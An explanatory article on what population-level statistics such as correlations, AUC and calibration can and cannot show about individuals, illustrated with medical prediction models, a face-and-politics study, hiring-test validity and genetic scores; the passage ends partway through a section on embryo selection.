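# From Population Accuracy to Claims About Individuals: What Correlations and AUCs Can and Cannot Show

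## Accuracy across a population and claims about one case

A correlation between a score and an outcome means that, across many people, those with higher scores tend to have more of the outcome. Using the score to state one person's outcome is a different claim, and it can be wrong for a large share of the people in whom researchers found the correlation.

Psychologists, doctors, prison services and AI developers all rely on such patterns. An employer buys a test because its scores correlate with job performance, and an AI company publishes its model's average score on a set of test questions. These are population-level figures, which summarise accuracy over many cases. The employer or customer usually wants an individual-level claim, for instance that this applicant will do well or that the model will get this task right. Whether the figure supports the claim depends on what the figure measures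 and on what "predict" means in the claim, which people seldom spell out.

### The figures

The correlation r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line across cases. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the explained variance, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If a hiring test correlates 0.5 with later job performance, it explains 25% of the variation in performance, and the other 75% comes from whatever the test does not pick up. At r = 0.2, it explains 4%. "Explained" is a technical term here. Kennaway (1998) points out in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* that drawing a line through a set of points does not in itself explain anything.

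For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a tumour is malignant, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The base rate is the share of cases with the outcome. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When predictions are well calibrated, 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome.

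The ADNEX model illustrates all three. It estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through its results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. Pairing each of those 434 women with each of the 460 whose tumours were benign gives about 200,000 pairs. ADNEX gave the higher probability to the woman with cancer in 91% of them, so its AUC was 0.91. Its calibration was worse. Its probabilities added up to roughly 350 cancers, but the actual number was 23% higher, so the probabilities were too low on the whole.

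The AUC could not have revealed that fault, because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a surgeon who followed the new numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

### Four meanings of "individual prediction"

Someone who says that a tool predicts outcomes for individuals could have any of four things in mind.

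| Meaning | Example | Figures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two people | "Ana is likelier than Ben to get dementia" | AUC, correlation |
| Giving one person a calibrated probability | "Ana's risk this year is 1%" | Calibration, read together with AUC |
| Estimating one person's value within a margin | "Ana is 52, give or take seven years" | Typical size of the errors, prediction interval |
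| Classifying one person correctly | "Ana's tumour is malignant" | Share of correct calls at a stated cut-off, share of flagged people who have the outcome |

An AUC measures ranking directly, and a correlation can be converted into a measure of ranking fairly easily. Kennaway did this for quantities that follow a bell curve. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher test score also has the higher outcome 56% of the time at r = 0.2, 67% at 0.5, and 80% at 0.8, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting who has the higher outcome is more reliable when the two scores are far apart, but the scores can't be used to identify which predictions will be wrong.

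*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) presents SleepFM, a model that estimates the risk of later disease from one night of recordings in a sleep laboratory. SleepFM reached a C-index of at least 0.75 for 130 conditions. The C-index is closely related to the AUC and is used for events that can happen at any time. In *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep* (Bai, 2026), Stanford's announcement of the work, co-author James Zou correctly explains that the model ranks every possible pair of people by who will have the event earlier, and that a C-index of 0.8 means the ranking matches what happened 80% of the time. The C-index does not show how likely either person in a pair is to fall ill.

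*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in the UK to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The model was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates closely matched the number of cases that later occurred. According to *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, a press release from DKFZ, the German cancer research centre where some of the developers work, the model's yearly heart attack risk for men aged 60 to 65 ranges from 4 in 10,000 to around 100 in 10,000. This 25-fold difference may well lead a doctor to treat men at the two extremes differently, but a man at the top of the range still has about a 99% chance of avoiding a heart attack that year.

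A tool can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between people. A doctor who told each of the 894 women in the ADNEX study that her risk was 49% would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have told them nothing about how they differed. A probability for one person is therefore informative only if the tool also separates people, which is why the AUC belongs beside calibration in the table. Even then, the probability describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people who share the same values for the variables in the model.

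When the outcome is a quantity, such as a person's age or income, a correlation does not directly show how far off an estimate will be, because it has no units. That requires the size of the errors or, better, a prediction interval, which is the range that will contain one new case's outcome with a stated probability. Thapa and colleagues also had SleepFM estimate people's ages from their sleep. The estimates correlated 0.88 with true age, which is very high by the standards of most research on people, yet they missed by 7.33 years on average. The correlation is high partly because the ages in the recordings varied widely, from 1 to 100 at Stanford's clinic. Among people who are all in their sixties, errors of seven years would be larger than most of the age differences between them.

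Classification is the most demanding of the four and probably what most readers take "predicts" to mean. It requires a cut-off, which an AUC does not specify. With the commonly recommended cut-off of 10% risk, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, and 164 of the flagged women had benign tumours. Among the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer. So 79% of its classifications were correct, while the AUC for the same model and the same women was 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low. Calibration improved and the AUC did not change, but the share of correct classifications fell markedly because more women with benign tumours now exceeded the 10% cut-off.

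AUC and accuracy at a cut-off can rank tools in opposite orders. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case with ten people, five of whom have the outcome, and a cut-off in the middle of the ranking. One classifier has an AUC of 0.84 and classifies six people correctly, while another has an AUC of 0.64 and classifies eight correctly. The second makes only two mistakes, but it ranks one person with the outcome last and one person without it first, which puts many pairs in the wrong order.

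The word "accuracy" is part of the trouble. *The Misuse of AUC* treats it as the share of correct yes-or-no calls and criticises government agencies for inferring it from an AUC. A reply, *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), objects that people in the field use the word in two distinct ways, and that some of the criticised statements used it in the broader sense of how strong the predictions are. That is a fair defence of the agencies' statisticians, but it is less help to a judge or a parent who knows only the everyday sense of "accurate". The US Justice Department, which sorts federal prisoners into risk levels with a tool called PATTERN, has acknowledged that the AUC gives no information about how accurate the "high risk" label is.

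News coverage of SleepFM had the same ambiguity. WKBW's *Researchers say AI can accurately predict 130 diseases from one night* reported the ranking figure as "over 80% accuracy" in identifying people's risks. If 80% were the share of correct predictions, it would be a poor result for most of these conditions. Of the 5,019 people in SleepFM's test group, 221 later developed dementia, so predicting "no dementia" for everyone would be right 96% of the time. That prediction would still be useless for telling who is at higher risk, because its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

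Delphi-2M can be judged on both its accuracy across a population and its predictions for individuals, because it can generate a person's future diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues simulated the futures of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60 and compared the results with their later records. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% were after 20 years. Using age and sex alone gave 12–13%. The model is well calibrated, with an average AUC of about 0.76, but its developers state that its predictions are compatible with a range of outcomes for any given individual. Scientific American's headline, *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*, suggests something closer to a list of the diseases one person will get, though it is qualified by the word "may". The article itself correctly describes estimates of risk.

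### Claims about the predictor and claims about the person measured

A capability claim is a statement that somebody or something can do a particular thing. People use accuracy figures to support capability claims about either the predictor or the person or AI model being measured. "This AI can tell your politics from your face", which grew out of studies of facial photographs, is a claim about the predictor. "This applicant can do the job" and "this model can do this task" are claims about the person or model being measured.

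A population-level figure is at least the right sort of evidence for a claim about the predictor, but it remains open which of the four meanings the word "tell" has. HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, said in a 2021 report quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues that an AUC above 0.60 suggests that a model is "able to distinguish between two classes fairly well". At 0.60, the model ranks the right person first in six out of ten pairs, compared with five by chance. HireVue's description is true of ranking, if generous, but an employer could easily take it to mean that the model sorts applicants into the right classes, which an AUC of 0.60 does not show.

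A test's accuracy figure describes the test, so a claim about one applicant needs further support. Kennaway observes that the problem arises twice, because the score may be only loosely related to the ability the test is meant to measure, and that ability may be only loosely related to what the employer wants to predict. An applicant who would have been excellent can be rejected for either reason. With AI models, the many cases are usually tasks instead of people. A benchmark score averages one model's results over a set of tasks, but the customer wants to know about one further task, which may or may not resemble those in the set.

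One wrong call therefore does little to refute a claim about a predictor. For example, ADNEX can flag a woman's benign tumour and still have an AUC of 0.91. But she cannot learn from the AUC whether her own tumour is malignant.

### Many decisions, one person

A predictor that is often wrong can still be useful to people who have thousands of decisions to make. Suppose an organisation must choose between two candidates 10,000 times, using a test that correlates only 0.2 with what it cares about. On Kennaway's figures, it will pick the better candidate about 5,600 times, compared with about 5,000 by tossing a coin. Large employers and health services benefit from gains like these 600 extra good choices. Despite the paper's title, Kennaway acknowledges that doing better than chance on average is sometimes all that anyone needs.

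The same is true of ADNEX, where the stakes are higher. If surgeons performed the extensive operation on all 894 women, 460 would have it needlessly. Using the 10% cut-off spares 296 of those women the extensive operation, but 20 women with cancer get the smaller one. A 10% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless extensive operation, so the 20 misses weigh as much as 180 needless operations. The 296 spared operations outweigh that, so the women benefit as a group. Yet each flagged woman still has a more than one in four chance that her tumour is benign.

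A model can improve results for a population without giving trustworthy risk estimates for the individuals in it. Barreñada and colleagues concede that this may look paradoxical, but they think the benefit to the population is reason enough to use the model, provided doctors are open with patients about the uncertainty. Kennaway is harsher, arguing that anyone who uses a test to decide about an individual is either drawing a conclusion about that individual which the correlation does not support, or is as indifferent to the individual case as a casino is to a single bet. That seems too stark, at least for medicine, because a surgeon can care a great deal about a woman and still have nothing better to go on than what happened to women with similar scans. But the casino comparison does help show that patients bear the errors, since mistakes average out for a hospital over hundreds of patients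 but not for someone having one operation.

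## How much error a correlation leaves in one prediction

The typical size of those errors can be calculated from the correlation alone if the score and the outcome are jointly normal. Roughly, this means that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line relates them, with the same amount of scatter all along it. Real data only approximate this, but the approximation is often good enough to show how useful a correlation is.

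To put both quantities on the same scale, we subtract the average from each value and divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. A standardised value of 0 is average, and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of people fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average.

### The best prediction and the spread around it

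Call the standardised score x and the standardised outcome y. A straight-line prediction multiplies x by some number b, so it misses by y − bx. The average of the squared misses over the whole population is

1 − 2br + b² = (b − r)² + (1 − r²)

The left side comes from multiplying out (y − bx)². For standardised quantities, x² and y² both average 1, and xy averages r by the definition of correlation. On the right side, only the first term depends on b, and it is zero when b equals r. So the best prediction is r times the score, and the average squared error that remains is 1 − r². Its square root, √(1 − r²), is the spread of actual outcomes around the prediction. The 95% prediction interval therefore runs 1.96 × √(1 − r²) either side of the prediction.

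In data that Karl Pearson published in 1896, which Wuensch (2015) cites in the teaching handout *CL*, the heights of fathers and sons correlated 0.40. Suppose that men in both generations average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, the handout's figures for young men. A father who is 72.5 inches tall is then one standard deviation above average. The best prediction for his son is 0.4 standard deviations above average, or 70.8 inches, with a 95% prediction interval of 65.8 to 75.8 inches. If the father's height is unknown, the interval is 64.2 to 75.2 inches. Knowing the father's height moves the interval up by about an inch and narrows it from about eleven inches to ten.

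The table gives the same quantities for a range of correlations. Its last column is the chance of correctly saying whether someone's outcome is above or below average.

| r | Explained variance | Remaining spread (standard deviations) | 95% prediction interval | Right side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.98 | ±1.92 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | ±1.87 | 60% |
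| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | ±1.70 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.71 | ±1.40 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 | ±0.85 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.14 | ±0.28 | 96% |

The spread of prediction errors shrinks slowly at first as the correlation rises. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, but because variance is in squared units, the errors are only 13% smaller than they would be without the test. Halving the errors takes a correlation of about 0.87, and cutting them to a tenth takes 0.995.

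If an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on a hiring test that correlates 0.5 with job performance, their predicted performance is half a standard deviation above average. The 95% prediction interval runs from 1.2 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above. In a workforce of 100, that range extends from about the twelfth-worst performer to the second-best.

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty about r but does not narrow this interval. Kennaway calculates that in a sample of 20 people, researchers would have to observe a correlation of 0.52 to be 95% confident that the true one is at least 0.2. With a million people, they would know r almost exactly, but if it were 0.2, the interval for the next person would still extend 1.92 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

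### Getting the right side of the average

The percentages in the last column have a geometric explanation. Each outcome equals r times the score x plus √(1 − r²) times e, where e is everything the score misses, standardised and unrelated to x. If we plot each person as a point, with x on the horizontal axis and e on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction.

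People with above-average scores fill the right half of the cloud. People with above-average outcomes fill another half, rotated from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. In the two opposite wedges between these halves, people are above average on one measure and below average on the other, so their scores predict the wrong side of average. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the wedges hold 60/180 of the cloud and the prediction is wrong for a third of people. At r = 0 the angle is 90 degrees and half the predictions are wrong. In general, the share of correct predictions is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

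The same formula gives the chance of ranking two random people correctly, because the difference between their scores correlates with the difference between their outcomes at the same r. Wuensch, following a 1994 paper by Dunlap, gives both probabilities for Pearson's data. The taller of two fathers has a 63% chance of having the taller son, and a father who is taller than average has the same chance of having a son who is taller than average.

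These are averages over everyone, including the many people whose scores are close to the middle and are almost no help in predicting whether their outcomes will be above or below average. At r = 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average on the test has a 72% chance of an above-average outcome, and someone two standard deviations above has an 88% chance.

### Kennaway's 95% standard

Scientists usually want at least 95% confidence before they announce a trend. Kennaway asked how high a correlation would have to be to give people taking a test the same confidence about their own results. The test would need a correlation of about 0.988 to put 95% of people on the right side of the average, and 0.9995 to do so for 99%. Correlations this high are almost unheard of in research on people. Kennaway cites a 1971 survey of the sociological literature in which only two of 281 correlations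 exceeded 0.6.

A tester could instead keep quiet about most people and classify only those with extreme scores, for whom the chance of being right is at least 95%. At r = 0.5 this means a score at least 2.85 standard deviations from average, and fewer than 5 people in 1,000 have one. The share rises to 43% at r = 0.9 and 81.5% at 0.99. At r = 0.2 the score would have to be about eight standard deviations from average. Kennaway worked out that if all six billion people then alive took such a test, there would be about one chance in 200,000 of finding even one person it could classify. (Kennaway adds that nobody should take the figure literally, since no one can measure a real distribution that far out.)

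Estimating how high someone's outcome will be is harder still. Guesses fall within five percentile points of the true position for 10% of people. With a correlation of 0.8, which counts as very high in most social science, predictions fall that close for only 25%. Reaching 95% takes a correlation of 0.997.

Kennaway also warns against using a correlation across people to infer what would happen to one person whose score changed. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. The correlation across typists would then have the opposite sign to the relationship within each typist. The figures in the table don't apply to claims about changes within a person, however high the correlation is.

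### Whether 95% is the right standard

The mathematics is correct, but the 95% threshold is a choice. A researcher who is unsure about a trend can wait and collect more data before publishing, but an employer has to hire someone and a surgeon has to pick an operation. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, it makes sense to choose the more likely outcome, even if the odds are only 56 to 44. Otherwise, the sensible cut-off can be far below 50%, as with ADNEX, where a 10% risk of cancer was enough to justify the bigger operation. Requiring 95% makes sense when wrongly saying yes is 19 times as bad as wrongly saying no. That might be about right for a public accusation, but it would be too strict for choosing between two job applicants.

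A weak predictor can also give calibrated probabilities if the predictor and the outcome are jointly normal. At r = 0.2, someone who scores two standard deviations above average has a 66% chance of an above-average outcome, and someone who scores two below has a 34% chance.

Weak predictors separate people more sharply when the outcome is unusual. At r = 0.2, a person two standard deviations above average on the test has about a 5.6% chance of ending up in the top 2.5% of the outcome, compared with 0.8% for a person two standard deviations below. An insurer or a health service could make good use of that sevenfold difference.

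Kennaway might not object to any of this, and explicitly does not ask anyone to stop using tests. But Kennaway also complains that researchers publish low correlations as evidence of a connection between two things when "in practice it demonstrates a lack of connection". That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.2 in a large sample is good evidence that two things are connected, even though it is poor evidence about any one person. A study of faces and politics shows how easily evidence of a connection gets confused with evidence about individuals.

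### Political orientation from a photograph

Earlier research had found that algorithms could guess people's politics from their photographs better than chance. The algorithms might have been picking up choices such as hairstyle, make-up or a smile. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tried to remove the influence of those choices. They used photographs of 591 people, 22 years old on average, at a private American university. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery and make-up, pulled back their hair and kept a neutral expression. The researchers combined each person's answers to five questions about their politics into a score on a scale from conservative to liberal.

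A facial-recognition network called VGGFace2 turned each photograph into 256 numbers, and a linear regression related those numbers to the political scores. The researchers predicted each person's score from a regression fitted to the other 590 people, so that person's own answers could not influence the prediction. They measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Guessing the average score for everyone gives an error of 1.

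| What the prediction used | r | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | .23 | .973 |
| Face only | .21 | .988 |
| Face, with age, gender and ethnicity controlled | .22 | .976 |
| Face plus age, gender and ethnicity | .31 | .950 |

To get the headline result of .22, Kosinski and colleagues first subtracted from each person's score the part that age, gender and ethnicity predicted, then used the face to predict what was left. This is a sensible way to test whether faces carry any information beyond demographics. The face-only row is closer to the situation of someone who simply wants to guess a stranger's politics from a photograph. In that row, seeing the photograph made the typical error 1.2% smaller than guessing the average. One of the five questions asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and the answers had a standard deviation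 of 1.34 points. The same proportional improvement on that question would reduce the typical error from 1.34 points to 1.32.

The face-only error is a little worse than the .978 implied by the formula √(1 − r²), which assumes that predictions are on the best possible scale. Doubling every prediction changes the errors but not the correlation or the AUC, so a model can have a respectable r or AUC even if its predictions are too spread out or too bunched together.

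If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of .22 would mean ranking two people correctly 57% of the time, but most participants were liberal, so this is only a rough guide. Always predicting the more common outcome would also look impressive, as with dementia in the SleepFM data. Only 49 of the 589 people who gave a party affiliation were Republicans, so predicting "not a Republican" for everyone would be right about 92% of the time.

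### "Accurately predict"

Kosinski and colleagues write that facial recognition algorithms "can accurately predict political orientation". They later acknowledge that a correlation of .22 "does not allow conclusively determining one's political views". This is true but understates the error, since it would also be true of a method that was right nine times out of ten. The study supports a weaker claim, that the predictions were better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from .15 to .30, well above zero, but even its upper end corresponds to ranking only about 60% of pairs correctly.

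The paper compares this result with two correlations from a 2001 review, .20 between job interviews and job success and .23 between alcohol and aggressiveness, and with an average effect of .19 in social and personality psychology. The finding is therefore of ordinary size for its field, and dismissing it as negligible would mean dismissing much of psychology too. But the comparison does not make the predictions accurate. On the formula above, an interview with a correlation of .20 puts the better of two applicants first about 56% of the time. The comparison sounds more impressive than that because employers trust interviews. The alcohol correlation is likewise a poor guide to whether any particular drinker will become aggressive.

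The researchers also asked 1,026 people online to judge the politics of the faces, and the abstract reports a correlation of .21 for humans, almost the same as the algorithm's. That figure is for the averaged judgments of 11 raters. A single rater's judgments correlated .02 with the truth, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so the study provides no evidence that one person can read another's politics from a neutral face. Only 145 of the photographs had 11 ratings, and the confidence interval for the .21 runs from .05 to .36. With 12 raters the correlation was .16, and with 13 it was .02. Kosinski and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop to the shrinking number of photographs, but the peak at 11 may be partly luck for the same reason.

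Journalists applied the claim more directly to individuals. Dolan (2024), in *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, wrote that the technology can predict "a person's political orientation with a surprising level of accuracy", but also called the correlation modest. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an algorithm "can accurately infer a person's political beliefs". It also quoted Kosinski as saying that showing someone your picture is "to some extent the equivalent to just telling you" your political orientation.

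The study's own data allow a check on that last comparison. People's answers to the single question about how liberal or conservative they are in general correlated .95 with the full five-question scale, partly because that question is one of the five. A correlation of .95 leaves a spread of 0.31 standard deviations, while the photograph, with demographics controlled, left 0.98, so a person's answer predicts their score much more accurately than their face does.

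### Why a weak result could still matter

Kosinski and colleagues give two reasons why a correlation of this size still matters. One is theoretical. They describe three ways in which faces and politics could become linked. People may treat someone differently because of their face, and the treatment may shape that person's views. Genes, hormones or upbringing may affect both. Or a person's habits, such as diet or frequent smiling, may gradually change their face. The test for any such link is whether the correlation stays above zero once hairstyle, expression and so on are accounted for, however poorly it predicts for one person. The one visible difference they could identify was that liberals tended to have smaller lower faces, with a correlation of only .14.

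The model also worked, though less well, on the official photographs of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, where its predictions correlated .13 with their party's leaning. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one university's students, but it does not rule out other explanations in the student sample, where the researchers recorded ethnicity only as white or not. Kosinski told Dolan that the results should count as tentative until independent researchers replicate them.

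The other reason is privacy. Companies and governments can photograph people without their knowledge, and people can't easily change the shape of their faces. Kosinski and colleagues argue that even moderately accurate predictions can have a large effect when applied to whole populations, for example in targeting political advertisements. Suppose a campaign wants to reach the more conservative half of a million people, and sends its advertisement to the 500,000 with the most conservative-looking faces. At r = .22, and assuming bell curves, about 285,000 of them would be in the conservative half, compared with 250,000 if the campaign picked people at random. Those 35,000 extra people are a real gain from photographs that cost almost nothing to collect. But age, gender and ethnicity predicted political orientation just as well in this study (r = .23), and campaigns often know those already.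 Photographs would be most useful combined with them.

The authors also expect performance to improve, noting that their sample was small, young and mostly liberal, that the images were low-resolution, and that VGGFace2 was built to recognise people rather than predict their politics. Kosinski's 2021 study of a million ordinary profile pictures reached an AUC of 72%, equivalent to r = .38, although those pictures included the hairstyles and expressions that the later study removed. Even a correlation of .38 would leave 92% of the spread in political orientation.

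The paper gives less attention to another privacy risk, which is worse when the predictions are poor. An official who believed the software could tell people's politics might use it to decide whom to question or refuse a job. With a correlation of .22, a large share of those people would not hold the views the official attributed to them, and they could not easily prove it.

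## Test scores, hiring and genetic scores: weak for one person, useful across many

Employers and schools usually have better evidence than a photograph, such as a test or an interview. Psychologists rate a test separately on reliability and validity, which correspond roughly to Kennaway's two reasons why a score can mislead. Reliability is how exactly the test measures, expressed as the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Some error is expected because the same person might do somewhat better or worse on another day or with different questions. Validity is how well the test predicts, and in hiring it usually means the correlation between scores and job performance.

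### How exact one score is

If someone could take a test many times without learning from it, their scores would scatter around an average, which psychologists call the true score. The typical size of that scatter is the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a test's reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±9 points. The margin for the difference between two people's scores is wider, at ±13 points, because both scores contain errors. If an employer prefers an applicant who scored 108 to one who scored 100, there is about a one in eight chance that the lower-scoring applicant has the higher true score.

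Very high and very low scores need a further correction. A score of 130 probably includes some good luck, since people with a true score of 125 who had a good day outnumber people with a true score of 135 who had a bad one. The best estimate of the true score is the average plus the reliability times the score's distance from the average. For a score of 130, that is 100 + 0.90 × 30, or 127, and the 95% range for the true score runs from 118 to 136. With a reliability of 0.60, the best estimate would be only 118.

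Making a test more precise does little to improve its predictions. Measurement error reduces a test's correlation with an outcome by multiplying it by the square root of the test's reliability. If a test with a reliability of 0.90 correlates 0.30 with job performance, a version with no measurement error would correlate 0.32. The standard deviation of performance among people with identical scores would still be 95% of that among applicants in general.

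### What an employer gains from a weak test

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and that 500 of them would do well. An employer who hires at random can expect about 100 of the 200 hires to do well. Suppose the employer instead hires the 200 people with the highest scores on a test that correlates 0.3 with job performance. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, about 134 of the hires, or two thirds, will do well.

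A test that correlates 0.3 with job performance explains only 9% of the variation in performance, but the employer's gain from using it is proportional to the correlation itself. The top fifth of applicants by score average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so their performance averages 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect test would raise that average to 1.4. The test therefore gives 30% of the largest possible gain, and an employer who fills hundreds of jobs can count on most of that 0.42.

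Of the 800 people who were turned away, about 366, or 46%, would have done well. An applicant who just missed the cut-off had about a 60% chance of doing well. Good applicants were turned away mostly because there were only 200 jobs. Even a perfect test would have turned away 300 of them, and random hiring would have turned away 400. The employer can tell a rejected applicant that others had better odds, but has little basis for saying that the applicant would have failed.

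### How well hiring methods predict

For two decades, the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that these methods remain useful but that their correlations with performance are considerably lower than previously thought.

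The dispute is over a statistical adjustment. Researchers can usually observe job performance only among people who got the job. If the employer used the test to choose them, the low scorers are missing and the correlation is smaller than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier reviewers calculated this adjustment from studies of applicants and then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, and employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them. Few low scorers were missing from those studies, so the adjustment was too large.

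The table compares the old and new estimates for several methods. The last column applies the 2022 estimates to the example above, in which half the applicants would do well and the employer hires the top fifth.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Good hires per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 | 74 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 72 |
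| Work sample (doing part of the job) | .54 | .33 | 69 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | 67 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 61 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 54 |

The estimate for ability tests has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16, or .22 after corrections. In the hiring example, a correlation of .22 means 62 good hires per 100, compared with 79 under the 1998 estimate of .51.

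Part of the difference between .16 and .22 comes from correcting for errors in the measure of performance, which is often a supervisor's rating. The 2022 review corrected for an assumed reliability of .60, which makes a correlation 29% larger. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a test relates to true performance, but the employer sees only the ratings. The correction also depends heavily on the assumed reliability. For example, Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for assessment centres, which are mostly used to select managers, from .29 to .33 only because new research put the reliability of managers' ratings at .46.

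An average across studies may also be far from what one employer would find. Sackett and colleagues report that the validity of structured interviews ranges from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings. In the hiring example, that range corresponds to between 60 and 87 good hires per 100. They suggest that a cautious employer consider the lower end of the range as well as the average. On that basis, a scored questionnaire about applicants' past experiences, with an average validity of .38 but a lower end of .26, might be a better choice than a structured interview.

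Employers can also combine methods. In the same paper, a weighted combination of six methods reached a validity of .61, and still reached .56 without the ability test. Even at .61, the spread of performance among applicants with the same combined score is 79% of the spread among all applicants.

Not everyone accepts the lower figures. Oh, Le and Roth argued that missing low scorers can matter in studies of existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues reply that this can happen, but only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlates above .70 with the test. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for continuing to use ability tests in hiring and admissions. Which validity figure is right matters a good deal to a large employer, because the benefit of a test is proportional to its validity. It matters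 less for predicting how one applicant will do, because even a validity of .51 leaves 86% of the spread in job performance among people with the same score.

### Genetic scores and school results

A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants, sometimes thousands, to predict a trait. Plomin and von Stumm (2021), in *Polygenic scores*, argue for using such scores even though they are weak. A score that explains 10% of the variance correlates only 0.32 with the trait, but people in the lowest tenth of scores for IQ have an average IQ of 92, and those in the highest tenth average 108. Unlike a school test, a genetic score is available from birth. Plomin and von Stumm also complain that critics hold genetic scores to a harsher standard than other predictors. In the UK, official ratings of school quality explain only 4% of the variance in exam results at 16, compared with 15%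 for genetic scores, but parents use the ratings to choose schools.

The complaint is fair. The averages of 92 and 108 are useful to researchers who study groups, but much less useful for one child. If a score that explains 10% of the variance predicts an IQ of 108, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 80 to 136.

Morris, Davies and Davey Smith (2020), in *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?*, tested what a genetic score would add to what a school already knows. They used data on 3,453 children in the west of England and a score derived from a genetic study of educational attainment. The score's correlation with exam results at 16 was 0.37, slightly lower than that of mothers' years of education (0.39) or fathers' (0.40).

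The researchers then found that pupils with results in the top tenth had higher genetic scores on average than other pupils, but the two groups' distributions overlapped almost completely. If scores and results follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.37 implies that about a quarter of the top pupils have below-average genetic scores, while 47% of the other pupils have above-average ones.

Test results from earlier years separated the two groups far better. Their AUCs for identifying the top tenth at 16 ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for two versions of the genetic score. Picking the tenth of pupils with the highest genetic scores would find 24% of the eventual top tenth, compared with 10% for picking at random and 51% for using information available at age 11. After the researchers accounted for earlier results and other information in school records, the genetic scores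 had AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.56.

Genes could still influence exam results despite that last finding. Morris and colleagues point out that genetic differences that affect learning at 16 probably affected it at 11 as well, so the earlier results already reflect them. The score could improve predictions a little for children starting school, who have no earlier results, but information about their parents still predicted better.

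### Choosing between embryos

Genetic scores have become stronger since these studies. In 2021, Plomin and von Stumm wrote that genetic scores could predict 7% of the variance in intelligence. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint from the embryo-testing company Herasight, reports 16.4% for a test of reasoning in UK Biobank, a large British health study. That is a correlation of about 0.41. Using this score narrows the 95% interval around a prediction of one person's IQ from ±29 points to ±27.

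Companies now sell parents predictions of which embryo will do best. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height and intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, describes the same claim and says fertility doctors and geneticists urge caution.

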